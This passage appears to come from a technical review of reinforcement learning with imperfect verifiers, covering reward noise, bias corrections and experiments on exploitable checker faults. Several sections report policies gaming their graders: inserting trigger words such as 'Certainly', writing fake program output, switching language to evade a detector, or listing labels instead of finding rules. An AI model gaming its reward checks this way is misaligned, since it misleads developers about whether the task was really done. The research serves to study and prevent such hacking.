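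Plesner and colleagues also set separate false positive and false negative rates, but their experiment can't show which error is worse, because each kind of error applied to a whole group of answers at once. If only the false negative occurs, every answer scores 0, and if only the false positive occurs, every answer scores 1, so the advantages are zero in both cases. If both occur, the advantages reverse. The expected advantage is therefore $(1-\mathrm{FP})(1-\mathrm{FN})A-\mathrm{FP}\,\mathrm{FN}\,A=JA$, which stays the same if the two rates are swapped.

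Noise had almost no effect in a small check on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy peaked at 60.0% with clean rewards, 60.4% with 5% of groups flipped and 60.3% with 30% flipped. But accuracy was already 54.0% before training, and each setting was run only once.

### Two language-model verifiers

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for the clean runs. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller one accepted were incorrect.

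The researchers measured each verifier on the outputs of the policy it had trained, so this result doesn't by itself show that false positives cause the damage. The share of a verifier's acceptances that are correct also depends on the policy, and it falls as the policy gets worse. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is correct in 95% of its acceptances if the policy is right 80% of the time, but in only 83% if the policy is right half of the time.

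The two verifiers may also make different kinds of error, and each trained only one policy. The surviving records don't show whether both runs used the same reward for answers without code. In the run with the smaller verifier, the verifier's reward rose while the real score fell, which suggests overoptimisation. To isolate the effect of verifier quality, researchers would need to test both verifiers on the same answers and repeat the training runs.

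### Using more rollouts to make up for errors

If noise only slows learning, more compute should make up for it. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. They flipped verdicts on individual rollouts, with false positive and false negative rates from 0% to 50%, and used 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. They ran each setting once, for one pass through the training problems, with a KL penalty of 0.01.

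More rollouts raised accuracy at every noise level but didn't close the gap to the clean runs. For the larger model, the researchers fitted the equation

$$\text{accuracy}=0.508+0.0344\log_2 G+0.565a+0.577b-0.936a^2-1.052b^2-1.978ab$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts, $a$ the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate. Each doubling of $G$ adds 3.4 points. With both error rates at 40%, the equation puts accuracy 18 points below the clean value, so closing the gap would take about 36 times as many rollouts, if the trend continued that far.

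Adding rollouts didn't close the gap between clean and noisy runs with the same number of rollouts. But more rollouts help the clean run too, so the remaining gap doesn't rule out using extra compute to make up for verifier errors. In additional runs, the larger model did better with 30% errors of both kinds and 64 rollouts than with no errors and 4 rollouts. Extra compute did offset the noise in that case, but it took 16 times as many rollouts.

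Mitsuhashi and colleagues also didn't test whether longer training would close the gap. They stopped after one pass because the training reward had levelled off well before then, which suggests a plateau. But they report that very noisy runs took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy. A fixed learning rate could produce such a plateau. Every update contains random error, and if the updates never get smaller, the policy keeps moving around below its best accuracy. Larger groups reduce this error, and the runs with 64 rollouts were steadier.

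The fitted equation doesn't support the paper's conclusion that false negatives always hurt while moderate false positives help. It predicts that a 10% rate of each error would raise accuracy by 7 points, although the measured accuracies generally fall as the error rates rise. With no false positives, it also predicts that accuracy rises until the false negative rate reaches 27%. The coefficients for the two kinds of error are almost equal, so the claimed difference between them depends on small details of a poor fit.

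### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the two error rates, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues borrow it from research on mislabelled training data. For a verdict $\tilde r$ of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\mathrm{FP}}{1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}}$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a reward of $0.9/0.7=1.286$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7=-0.143$. The average reward is then $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ for a right answer and $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$ for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier.

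Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this approach a backward correction. A forward correction instead reweights each rollout in the update and requires only the false negative rate. An accepted rollout gets a weight of FN and a rejected one gets $-(1-\mathrm{FN})$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The weights of right answers average $0.8\times0.2-0.2\times0.8=0$, and those of wrong answers average $0.1\times0.2-0.9\times0.8=-0.7$, which is $-J$. The expected update points in the same direction as a clean one but is $J$ times as large.

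Random errors with a positive $J$ don't change the average direction of the update for a single prompt, and neither do the two corrections, which only shift the reward or multiply it by a constant. The corrections can help by restoring the reward's strength relative to a KL penalty, or by rebalancing prompts that have different error rates. They don't remove the random variation in each update, and the backward correction enlarges it along with the signal.

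GRPO cancels the backward correction altogether, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with the square root of an estimate of the noise-free variance:

$$Z=\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\mathrm{FN}(1-\mathrm{FN})+(1-\bar r)\,\mathrm{FP}(1-\mathrm{FP})}{J^2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average corrected reward. In the example above, if the policy is right half the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505, of which 0.255 comes from errors. Subtracting that part leaves 0.25, the variance under a perfect verifier, and the advantage gap between right and wrong answers rises from 1.41 back to 2.

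Small groups make this estimate unreliable. If the verifier accepts seven of eight rollouts, $Z$ is about −0.09, but a variance cannot be negative. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive constant, and the size of the update then depends on that constant.

They tested the correction mainly with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy without and with the correction, for $J=0.7$ (10% false positives and 20% false negatives) and $J=0.3$ (30% false positives and 40% false negatives).

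| Policy and test | No errors | $J=0.7$, without / with | $J=0.3$, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% / 71.2% | 62.2% / 68.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% / 71.0% | 50.2% / 54.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% / 43.3% | 34.2% / 39.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% / 51.7% | 52.6% / 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% / 45.2% | 24.9% / 31.6% |

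The correction helped in every row, but it isn't clear why. In Dr. GRPO with one pair of error rates for all prompts, it multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. With an optimiser such as Adam, which largely cancels changes in scale, this is almost the same as weakening the KL penalty. Llama-3.2-1B scored 5 points higher with corrected noise than with no noise, so its clean run was probably not using the best settings. Comparing the corrected run with an uncorrected run that has a weaker KL penalty would show whether the correction has any other benefit.

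Outside such experiments, developers have to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, made half of the correct solutions wrong by changing numbers, and counted each reward model's mistakes on the resulting set. One reward model had a false positive rate of 21.6% and a false negative rate of 32.4%. For another, AceMath-7B-RM, the rates were 2.0% and 39.2%. In training with Dr. GRPO, correcting for these rates raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On a programming benchmark, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

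A solution with changed numbers may be easier or harder to detect than a policy's own mistakes, which also change during training. The measured rates also did not predict which reward model would train the better policy. AceMath-7B-RM had the higher $J$, 0.59 against 0.46, but trained a worse policy in all three uncorrected comparisons.

Another result suggests that some of the gains may be due to chance. With GRPO, the backward correction alone should leave training unchanged, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If the runs with and without the correction used the same accept-or-reject verdicts, these differences can only be variation between runs, and the 3.7-point fall is larger than the 2.7 and 2.8 points gained from the full correction. El Mansouri and colleagues instead take the fall as evidence that the variance adjustment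 is necessary.

Other methods assume an error rate without measuring it. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) adjusts GRPO's advantages for an assumed flip rate, which works more like a tunable training setting than a measurement. With the rate set to 10%, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy rose from 49% to 54% within 50 steps, while ordinary GRPO levelled off at 51% to 52%.

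### Why the measured losses differ

The table compares results from experiments with low values of $J$.

| Experiment | What flips together | $J$ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, Python | One rollout | 0.3 | 4.8 or 6.2 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | All rollouts for a question | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Qwen3 8B, Python | Whole group | 0.4 | 2.0 |
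| The same | Whole group | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues, five policies, mathematics | One rollout | 0.3 | 0.2 to 27.4 |

A delay in learning reduces the gain much less once the clean policy has levelled off. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the policy saw each problem twice and kept 23% to 40% of the clean gain at $J=0.3$. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, it saw each problem about 33 times and kept 95% of the gain at $J=0.4$ and 79% at $J=0.2$. Gupta and Joshi also list the training budget among the factors that turn a delay into a loss.

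Plesner and colleagues' policy also benefited because the random errors were redrawn at every visit to a problem. With a 30% chance of a flip at each of 33 visits, a given problem has less than a 1% chance of getting the wrong sign more often than the right one. If the errors were permanent, as with wrong reference answers, 30% of the problems would push the policy the wrong way at every visit. Lv and colleagues' policy saw no problem twice in 150 steps, so the errors could cancel only across different problems.

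The experiments by Lv et al., Rad et al. and Plesner et al. used no KL penalty, while those by Mitsuhashi et al. and El Mansouri et al. did. With a penalty, noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning, which might explain some of the larger losses. But the experiments with a penalty also used smaller policies, and nobody has varied the penalty and the noise together across these settings.

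PPO and GRPO use clipping to limit how far one batch of rollouts can change a token's probability. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, a positive advantage can't raise the probability further once it has risen by 28%, but a negative advantage can still lower it. Past that limit, flipped verdicts don't cancel out, because some lower the probability and none raise it. Noise then keeps the policy near the version that generated the rollouts, an effect that the factor $1-2p$ leaves out. El Mansouri and colleagues found that clipping stabilised noisy training but didn't replace their correction.

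The effect of noisy rewards varies with the starting policy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the gains from noisy rewards on Qwen2.5 don't transfer to Llama and OLMo models. But Llama models aren't always more sensitive to noise than Qwen models. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing at $J=0.3$, while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' mathematics runs, but in Plesner and colleagues' Python runs it peaked between 0.643 and 0.678 with noise and at 0.658 without it.

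What a policy learned before reinforcement learning seems to matter more than its model family. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that after further pretraining on mathematical text, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. If a policy already produces many right answers, training can reinforce them even with a noisy verifier.

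## Errors that the model can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a verifier's systematic errors, but not random flips. Egashira and colleagues gave a perfect verifier one fault at a time. Some faults only delayed training, others held the policy at a lower accuracy, and one destroyed its ability to do the task.

### Faulty verifiers for decimal arithmetic

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They tried five kinds of fault:

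- **Random flips.** The verifier accepts 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejects 20% or 50% of right ones.
- **Rejected formats.** It rejects right answers that contain a common mark for displaying equations. In another version, it rejects right answers that lack the mark.
- **Rejected English.** It rejects right answers written in English.
- **Accepted near misses.** It accepts wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the correct value.
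- **Accepted keywords.** It accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" or, in another run, "python".

The table gives the share of 500 new problems that each policy solved in one attempt after training.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
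| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the equation mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the correct value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
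| Accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the random flips as errors that delay learning. That fits the results for Qwen, which lost at most 3.4 points, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. OLMo lost only 6.1 points when the verifier accepted half of its wrong answers, although $J$ is 0.5 in both cases. The learning equation of Rad and colleagues predicts that, at the same $J$, rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones if the policy already solves most of its problems.

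When the verifier rejected answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned nearly as well as with a perfect verifier. Even a verifier that rejected answers in English only delayed learning for longer. It rejected almost every right answer at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive text that the language detector misclassified. A policy can't avoid the error if the verifier rejects every answer on some topic, because it then gets no useful signal for improving on that topic.

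The near-miss verifiers caused plateaus. By about step 50 they accepted nearly every wrong answer, because the policy had learned to give answers close to the correct one. All four rollouts in a group then usually earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. The Qwen policies that plateaued had gained less than the table suggests, since the model already solved 53.3% of the problems before RL training if it was sampled less randomly.

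The verifier rewarded both keywords equally, but the results were very different because the policies learned other behavior along with each word. Policies trained with "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum mostly correctly, while those trained with "python" wrote something resembling a program and then made up its output.

These patterns held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and in shorter runs with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, OLMo collapsed when the verifier both accepted "Certainly" and rejected English, though neither fault alone caused a collapse.

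### Conditional advantage and starting frequency

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. It is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing the trigger:

$$C(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[A^*(y)\;\big|\;y\text{ contains }t\big]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of a sampled answer $y$ under the perfect verifier.

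In the earlier group of eight, for example, the three right answers have a true advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones have −0.77. A phrase that appears in two right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of $(1.29+1.29-0.77)/3=+0.60$. A phrase that appears in one right answer and three wrong ones has a conditional advantage of $(1.29-3\times0.77)/4=-0.26$. A real estimate averages over many problems.

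The researchers measured this quantity on 9,216 answers from the untrained OLMo model. They then trained 51 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. The table shows four of these policies.

| Accepted phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
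| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct working. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapses. One of these was "reason step by", which led the policy to repeat its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage did little harm, because they became rarer during training.

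A trigger's starting frequency probably matters because the trigger has to spread before the policy learns to solve the problems. If a share $b$ of the answers without the trigger are right, those answers earn $b$ on average. Answers with the trigger always earn 1, which is $1-b$ more. This gap is 0.8 when the policy solves 20% of problems but only 0.1 when it solves 90%. A phrase with a starting frequency of 12.8% appears in about 42% of groups of four, compared with 22% for a frequency of 5.9%, so the policy has more chances to learn the common phrase while the gap is large. Once all answers contain the phrase, they all earn 1, and accuracy depends on the behaviour that came with it.

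The error also has to be reliable to make training collapse completely. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the error. At these rates, a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.8 or 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earns 1, so the policy still gets more reward for answering correctly.

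The conditional advantage and the starting frequency predict the kind of outcome better than the size of the accuracy loss. Gupta and Joshi summarise the loss as following the product of the two, but the losses in the table's four runs don't follow that order. Products of 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017 go with final accuracies of 68%, 72%, 89% and 2%, respectively. The evidence is also limited to phrases with a starting frequency of 5% to 15%, and the pattern was less consistent for single words.

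Both quantities depend on the policy as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two policies had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted "Certainly", this model levelled off much lower than the others, probably because it could already write many correct answers without the word.

### Why a one-sided tolerance did more damage

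Egashira and colleagues also halved the near-miss interval, so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either slightly too high or slightly too low. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than the one with the full interval, but the policies trained with it were worse, especially with OLMo.

Suppose the correct value is 100 and the policy's answers fall within 5 of some central value. A verifier that accepts 90 to 110 accepts every answer when the centre is 100, so the reward does not push the centre away from 100. A verifier that accepts 100 to 110 rejects about half of the answers when the centre is 100 but accepts all of them when it is 105, so it trains the policy to give answers that are consistently too high. The one-sided verifier would nevertheless have scored better on false positive rate, and on $J$, at the start of training.

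A symmetric tolerance isn't always safe either. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already get close to the right answer, training collapsed at every tolerance tested except the narrowest, 0.01%.

### Alternating with a perfect verifier

More training can't fix a plateau in which every answer earns the same reward, so Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier would help. Using it in one step out of ten turned the plateaus into something close to a delay. The "python" run still collapsed, though slightly more slowly, and they had to use the perfect verifier in every second step to prevent this.

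In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything and no longer affected the updates, so the policy learned from the steps with the perfect verifier. If the perfect verifier is used at one step in ten, 50 of 500 steps are useful. This is practical if the perfect verifier is a slow program or an expensive model, but less so if it is a person.

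Developers need some independent check of this kind unless they already know something about the verifier's errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that the training record alone isn't enough to determine whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. The verdicts can be the same in two cases even if every accepted answer is right in one and some are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it produces the same rewards, gradients and answers in both cases, and no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers. Moya and colleagues instead check whether some of the accepted answers are correct and use the results to correct the training updates.

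### Unit tests that accept faulty programs

The faults above are artificial, and real ones can be less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two test suites for the same Python problems. The weak suite has about three tests per problem, and the stronger one has about 105 different tests. The author fixed the main analysis in advance, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with each suite.

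Although the training reward was inflated by 8.37 points, the two groups scored almost the same when the stronger tests graded them on 292 other problems. The group trained with the stronger suite led by 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). In the runs with the weak suite, the share of rewarded programs that the stronger tests rejected rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The 800-step runs showed no growth in this share either, although in one of the two model families the statistical test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

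The gap is small, but training improved accuracy by only about 2 to 3 points on the new MBPP problems and less than 2 points on the others. The interval is therefore consistent with the weak test suite having reduced the improvement by roughly a third.

The stronger suite isn't perfect either. An audit of all 2,821 programs that the weak suite accepted and the stronger one rejected found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others were rejected for another reason, such as a faulty test or a time limit.

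In this study, 16 programs per problem were sampled from the untrained model. The number that the weak suite wrongly accepted predicted which problems would produce wrongly rewarded programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs that the weak suite later rewarded. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one trick.

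### A logic checker that accepts lists

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports hacking that came from a different real weakness in the checker. The policy reads descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to state a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the output assigns the right label to each train, so a policy can pass by listing the labels without finding a rule.

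The researchers also built a stricter checker that renames the trains and cars without changing their properties, then tests the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

In one experiment, two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for about 500 steps, one with a lenient checker and the other with a strict one, and both checkers' scores were recorded throughout. With the lenient checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The lenient score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because there was only one run with each checker, the experiment shows that the lenient checker can cause reward hacking but not how reliably it does so. A 200-step run would have ended before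 the problem appeared.

Tests of released models fit this result. OLMo 3 32B produced no such lists on 1,000 puzzles, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which was trained with more reinforcement learning, produced 13. Across all the models tested, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the puzzles, where honest solutions earn fewer rewards.

### Why only one of these errors spread

Listing the labels works on every puzzle, but a faulty program that passes the weak tests for one problem is useless on the others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how much this difference matters. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the false positive rate constant.

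The reason sharing matters is that all problems update the same parameters. Let $V$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $u$ the share of problems on which it accepts a particular wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts that answer, its reward is $1-V$ above average, and elsewhere it is $V$ below. If the policy gives the answer equally often on every problem and every problem has the same influence, the average push is

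$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

With $V=0.4$, a wrong answer gets a push of −0.35 if the verifier accepts it on 5% of problems and +0.6 if the verifier accepts it on all of them. Li and colleagues derive a version that weights each problem by how often the policy gives the answer there and how strongly the problems affect one another. They warn that other effects are about as large, so the formula indicates a direction but can't predict the final rate.

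In the main experiment, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong before training. Training lowered this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer and raised it to 16% when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second. The 16% is an average over ten runs whose results varied widely, but with ordinary sampled GRPO the share rose much more, by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

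Li and colleagues suggest that this might explain why policies exploit some verifiers and not others, but they haven't tested the idea on a full-sized language model. The explanation fits the logic puzzles well. It fits the leaky unit tests less well, because the share of wrong programs there stayed flat instead of falling. Perhaps faulty programs for different problems have so little in common that training on one problem hardly affects the others. The two studies also used different tasks, model sizes and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. Egashira and colleagues' keywords and tolerances worked on every problem, which would make them unusually easy to exploit if this explanation is right.

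The pattern of errors also affects which repairs are worth making. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed either one wrong answer shared by all problems or the same number of scattered ones. True accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the shared answer and 90.9% when they removed the scattered ones, and the gap grew to 38 points at a higher learning rate.

### Can a test before training identify a dangerous verifier?

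*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) reports more success with a test run before training. Its policies, with about 4 billion parameters, explained the decisions of access-control programs by naming the features that mattered. An exact program could score these explanations, so the researchers could measure how often a faulty verifier preferred the worse of two. This rate is one minus the verifier's pairwise accuracy, with ties counted as half.

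Training with the exact score raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One faulty verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalise unnecessary ones. It gave the worse explanation a higher score 21% of the time, and policies trained with it learned to name too many features, which reduced their true scores to 0.667 and 0.639. Another verifier used an outdated copy of the access rules. Its scores were often too low, but it ranked explanations mostly correctly, and policies trained with it reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840.

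For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too generously did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this relation after the training runs. In ten further runs with different software, the generous verifier again reduced accuracy every time, but by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The test can therefore help identify a dangerous verifier, but it does not predict how much accuracy will be lost.

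### The survey's conclusion and its evidence

Gupta and Joshi draw a similar conclusion from 58 studies: "Structure decides the regime; rate decides the cost within it." Errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapses, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Random errors mostly slow learning, apart from the losses under fixed budgets and KL penalties. Systematic errors that the policy can't trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect.

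The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models above 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematics problems. Several central results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The earlier training data of some Qwen models probably included the test problems, which makes their gains hard to interpret. The survey also takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so the other studies didn't arrive at it independently.

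The main rule is also partly circular. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable if the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, but researchers have usually learned whether an error is exploitable only by training the policy. To predict new cases, they would have to measure exploitability before training. Conditional advantage is one way to do that, but so far the evidence for it comes from arithmetic problems with triggers the researchers chose.

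## Matching rules against trained verifiers in mathematics

The usual verifier for mathematics is a matching rule, which errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. A language model can recognise many of the correct answers that the rule rejects, but it may also accept wrong answers that the policy can learn to write. Researchers have therefore trained policies with rules, models, and hybrids in which a model rechecks only the answers that the rule rejects.

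### How a rule compares two answers

A rule-based checker extracts the final answer and standardizes its text, for example by removing spaces and rewriting equivalent LaTeX commands in a single form. It then compares the result with the answer key. The simplest checkers compare only the text. Others, such as Hugging Face's Math-Verify, parse both answers as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a checker that accepts an answer if the text matches and otherwise uses Math-Verify's comparison. Its developers ruled out two other checkers because one lost exponents when reading an answer and the other sometimes stalled.

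*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule rejecting a correct answer. The question asks for an angle, the key has $\pi/4$, and the policy writes 45°. A person who has read the question knows that these are the same angle, but a program that ignores the degree sign compares 0.785 with 45 and finds them unequal.

### How often rules reject right answers

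Huang and colleagues tested three matching rules on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from four training sets. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the key, and it closely agreed with two human annotators. At least 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct. The table shows the share of correct answers that the rules rejected.

| Rule | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 |
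|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl's checker (text only) | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% |

The paper's headline figure of 14% is the average for the text-only checker. Math-Verify, which the training runs used, averaged 7%, but it rejected 53% of correct answers on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from physics, finance and other fields.

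In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited checkers without using any model's answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be an error. The audit covered a text normaliser, two settings of Math-Verify, and a cascade that compares text, then numerical values, then symbolic expressions.

| Checker | Accepted, of the rewrites it claims to handle | Accepted, of all 31,266 rewrites |
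|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser | 95.2% | 87% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

Xin compares the checkers using the middle column, which leaves out forms outside each checker's stated scope. The last column adds those forms back, using the rejection rates Xin reports for them. On this common set of forms, the text normaliser is no better than the cascade, and the two gave different results on only 0.4% of the rewrites that both judged.

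Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures of Math-Verify's default setting. For example, it accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The cascade never rejected a right answer that it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. In training, a missing verdict has the same effect as a rejection if the program gives such answers no reward.

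The cascade also accepted some wrong answers. Its numerical tolerance is 0.01% of the key, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the key was at least 10,000 and none when the key was smaller. This error may do little harm, because 0.01% was the only tolerance that didn't make Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Xin didn't train any policies to test this.

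Real policies don't write all these forms equally often, so Xin's percentages aren't error rates for training. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a different mix of causes when it tested a rule-based verifier, Prime Verifier, on the answers of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The verifier most often failed on wording, as when the key had "any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Formatting came second and notation third. Wording failures are harder to fix than formatting problems such as full stops, which are easy to strip, because no list of rules covers every way to word an answer.

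Two language models agreed that 87,000 of the 226,000 answers that the rule-based Prime Verifier rejected were correct. This 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't a false negative rate, which is a share of correct answers. The reasoning model wrote about a million answers in total. If most of the answers Prime Verifier accepted were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of correct answers, which is close to Huang and colleagues' figures.

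### Why rejections matter more as the policy improves

Rules reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues found that rules accepted an average of 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and a higher share from two weaker models. They suggest this is because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms.

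Rejecting right answers also does more harm as the policy improves, even if the error rate stays constant. Suppose a rule rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the policy is right 20% of the time, about 3% of the rejected answers are right. If it is right 80% of the time, 36% are. If the rejections are random, Rad and colleagues' learning equation implies that learning is 92% as fast as with a perfect verifier on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, but only 62% as fast on one that it solves 90% of the time.

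Formatting errors are systematic, and a policy can avoid some of them. Egashira and colleagues' policies stopped using a format that the verifier always rejected. But a policy has no access to the answer key. If the key has $\pi/4$ for one problem and 60° for the next, a policy that always answers in the same unit will fail the matching rule on one of them, so longer training may not remove the error.

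### Training with a rule, a hybrid and a fine-tuned verifier

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DeepScaleR problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. One run used Math-Verify alone. The others added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could overrule Math-Verify's rejections:

- **Untrained.** DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier.
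- **Fine-tuned.** The same model after training on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's.
- **General-verifier.** A published model that other researchers had trained to verify answers.

All three write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The table shows each complete verifier's errors on a fixed set of DeepScaleR answers alongside the policy's best average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The policy's average accuracy started at 41.0%.

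| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Accepted answers that are right | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 6.5% | 99.5% | 55.0% |
| With the untrained model | 3.2% | 98.6% | 57.3% |
| With the fine-tuned model | 2.7% | 98.3% | 55.6% |
| With general-verifier | 1.3% | 99.4% | 57.0% |

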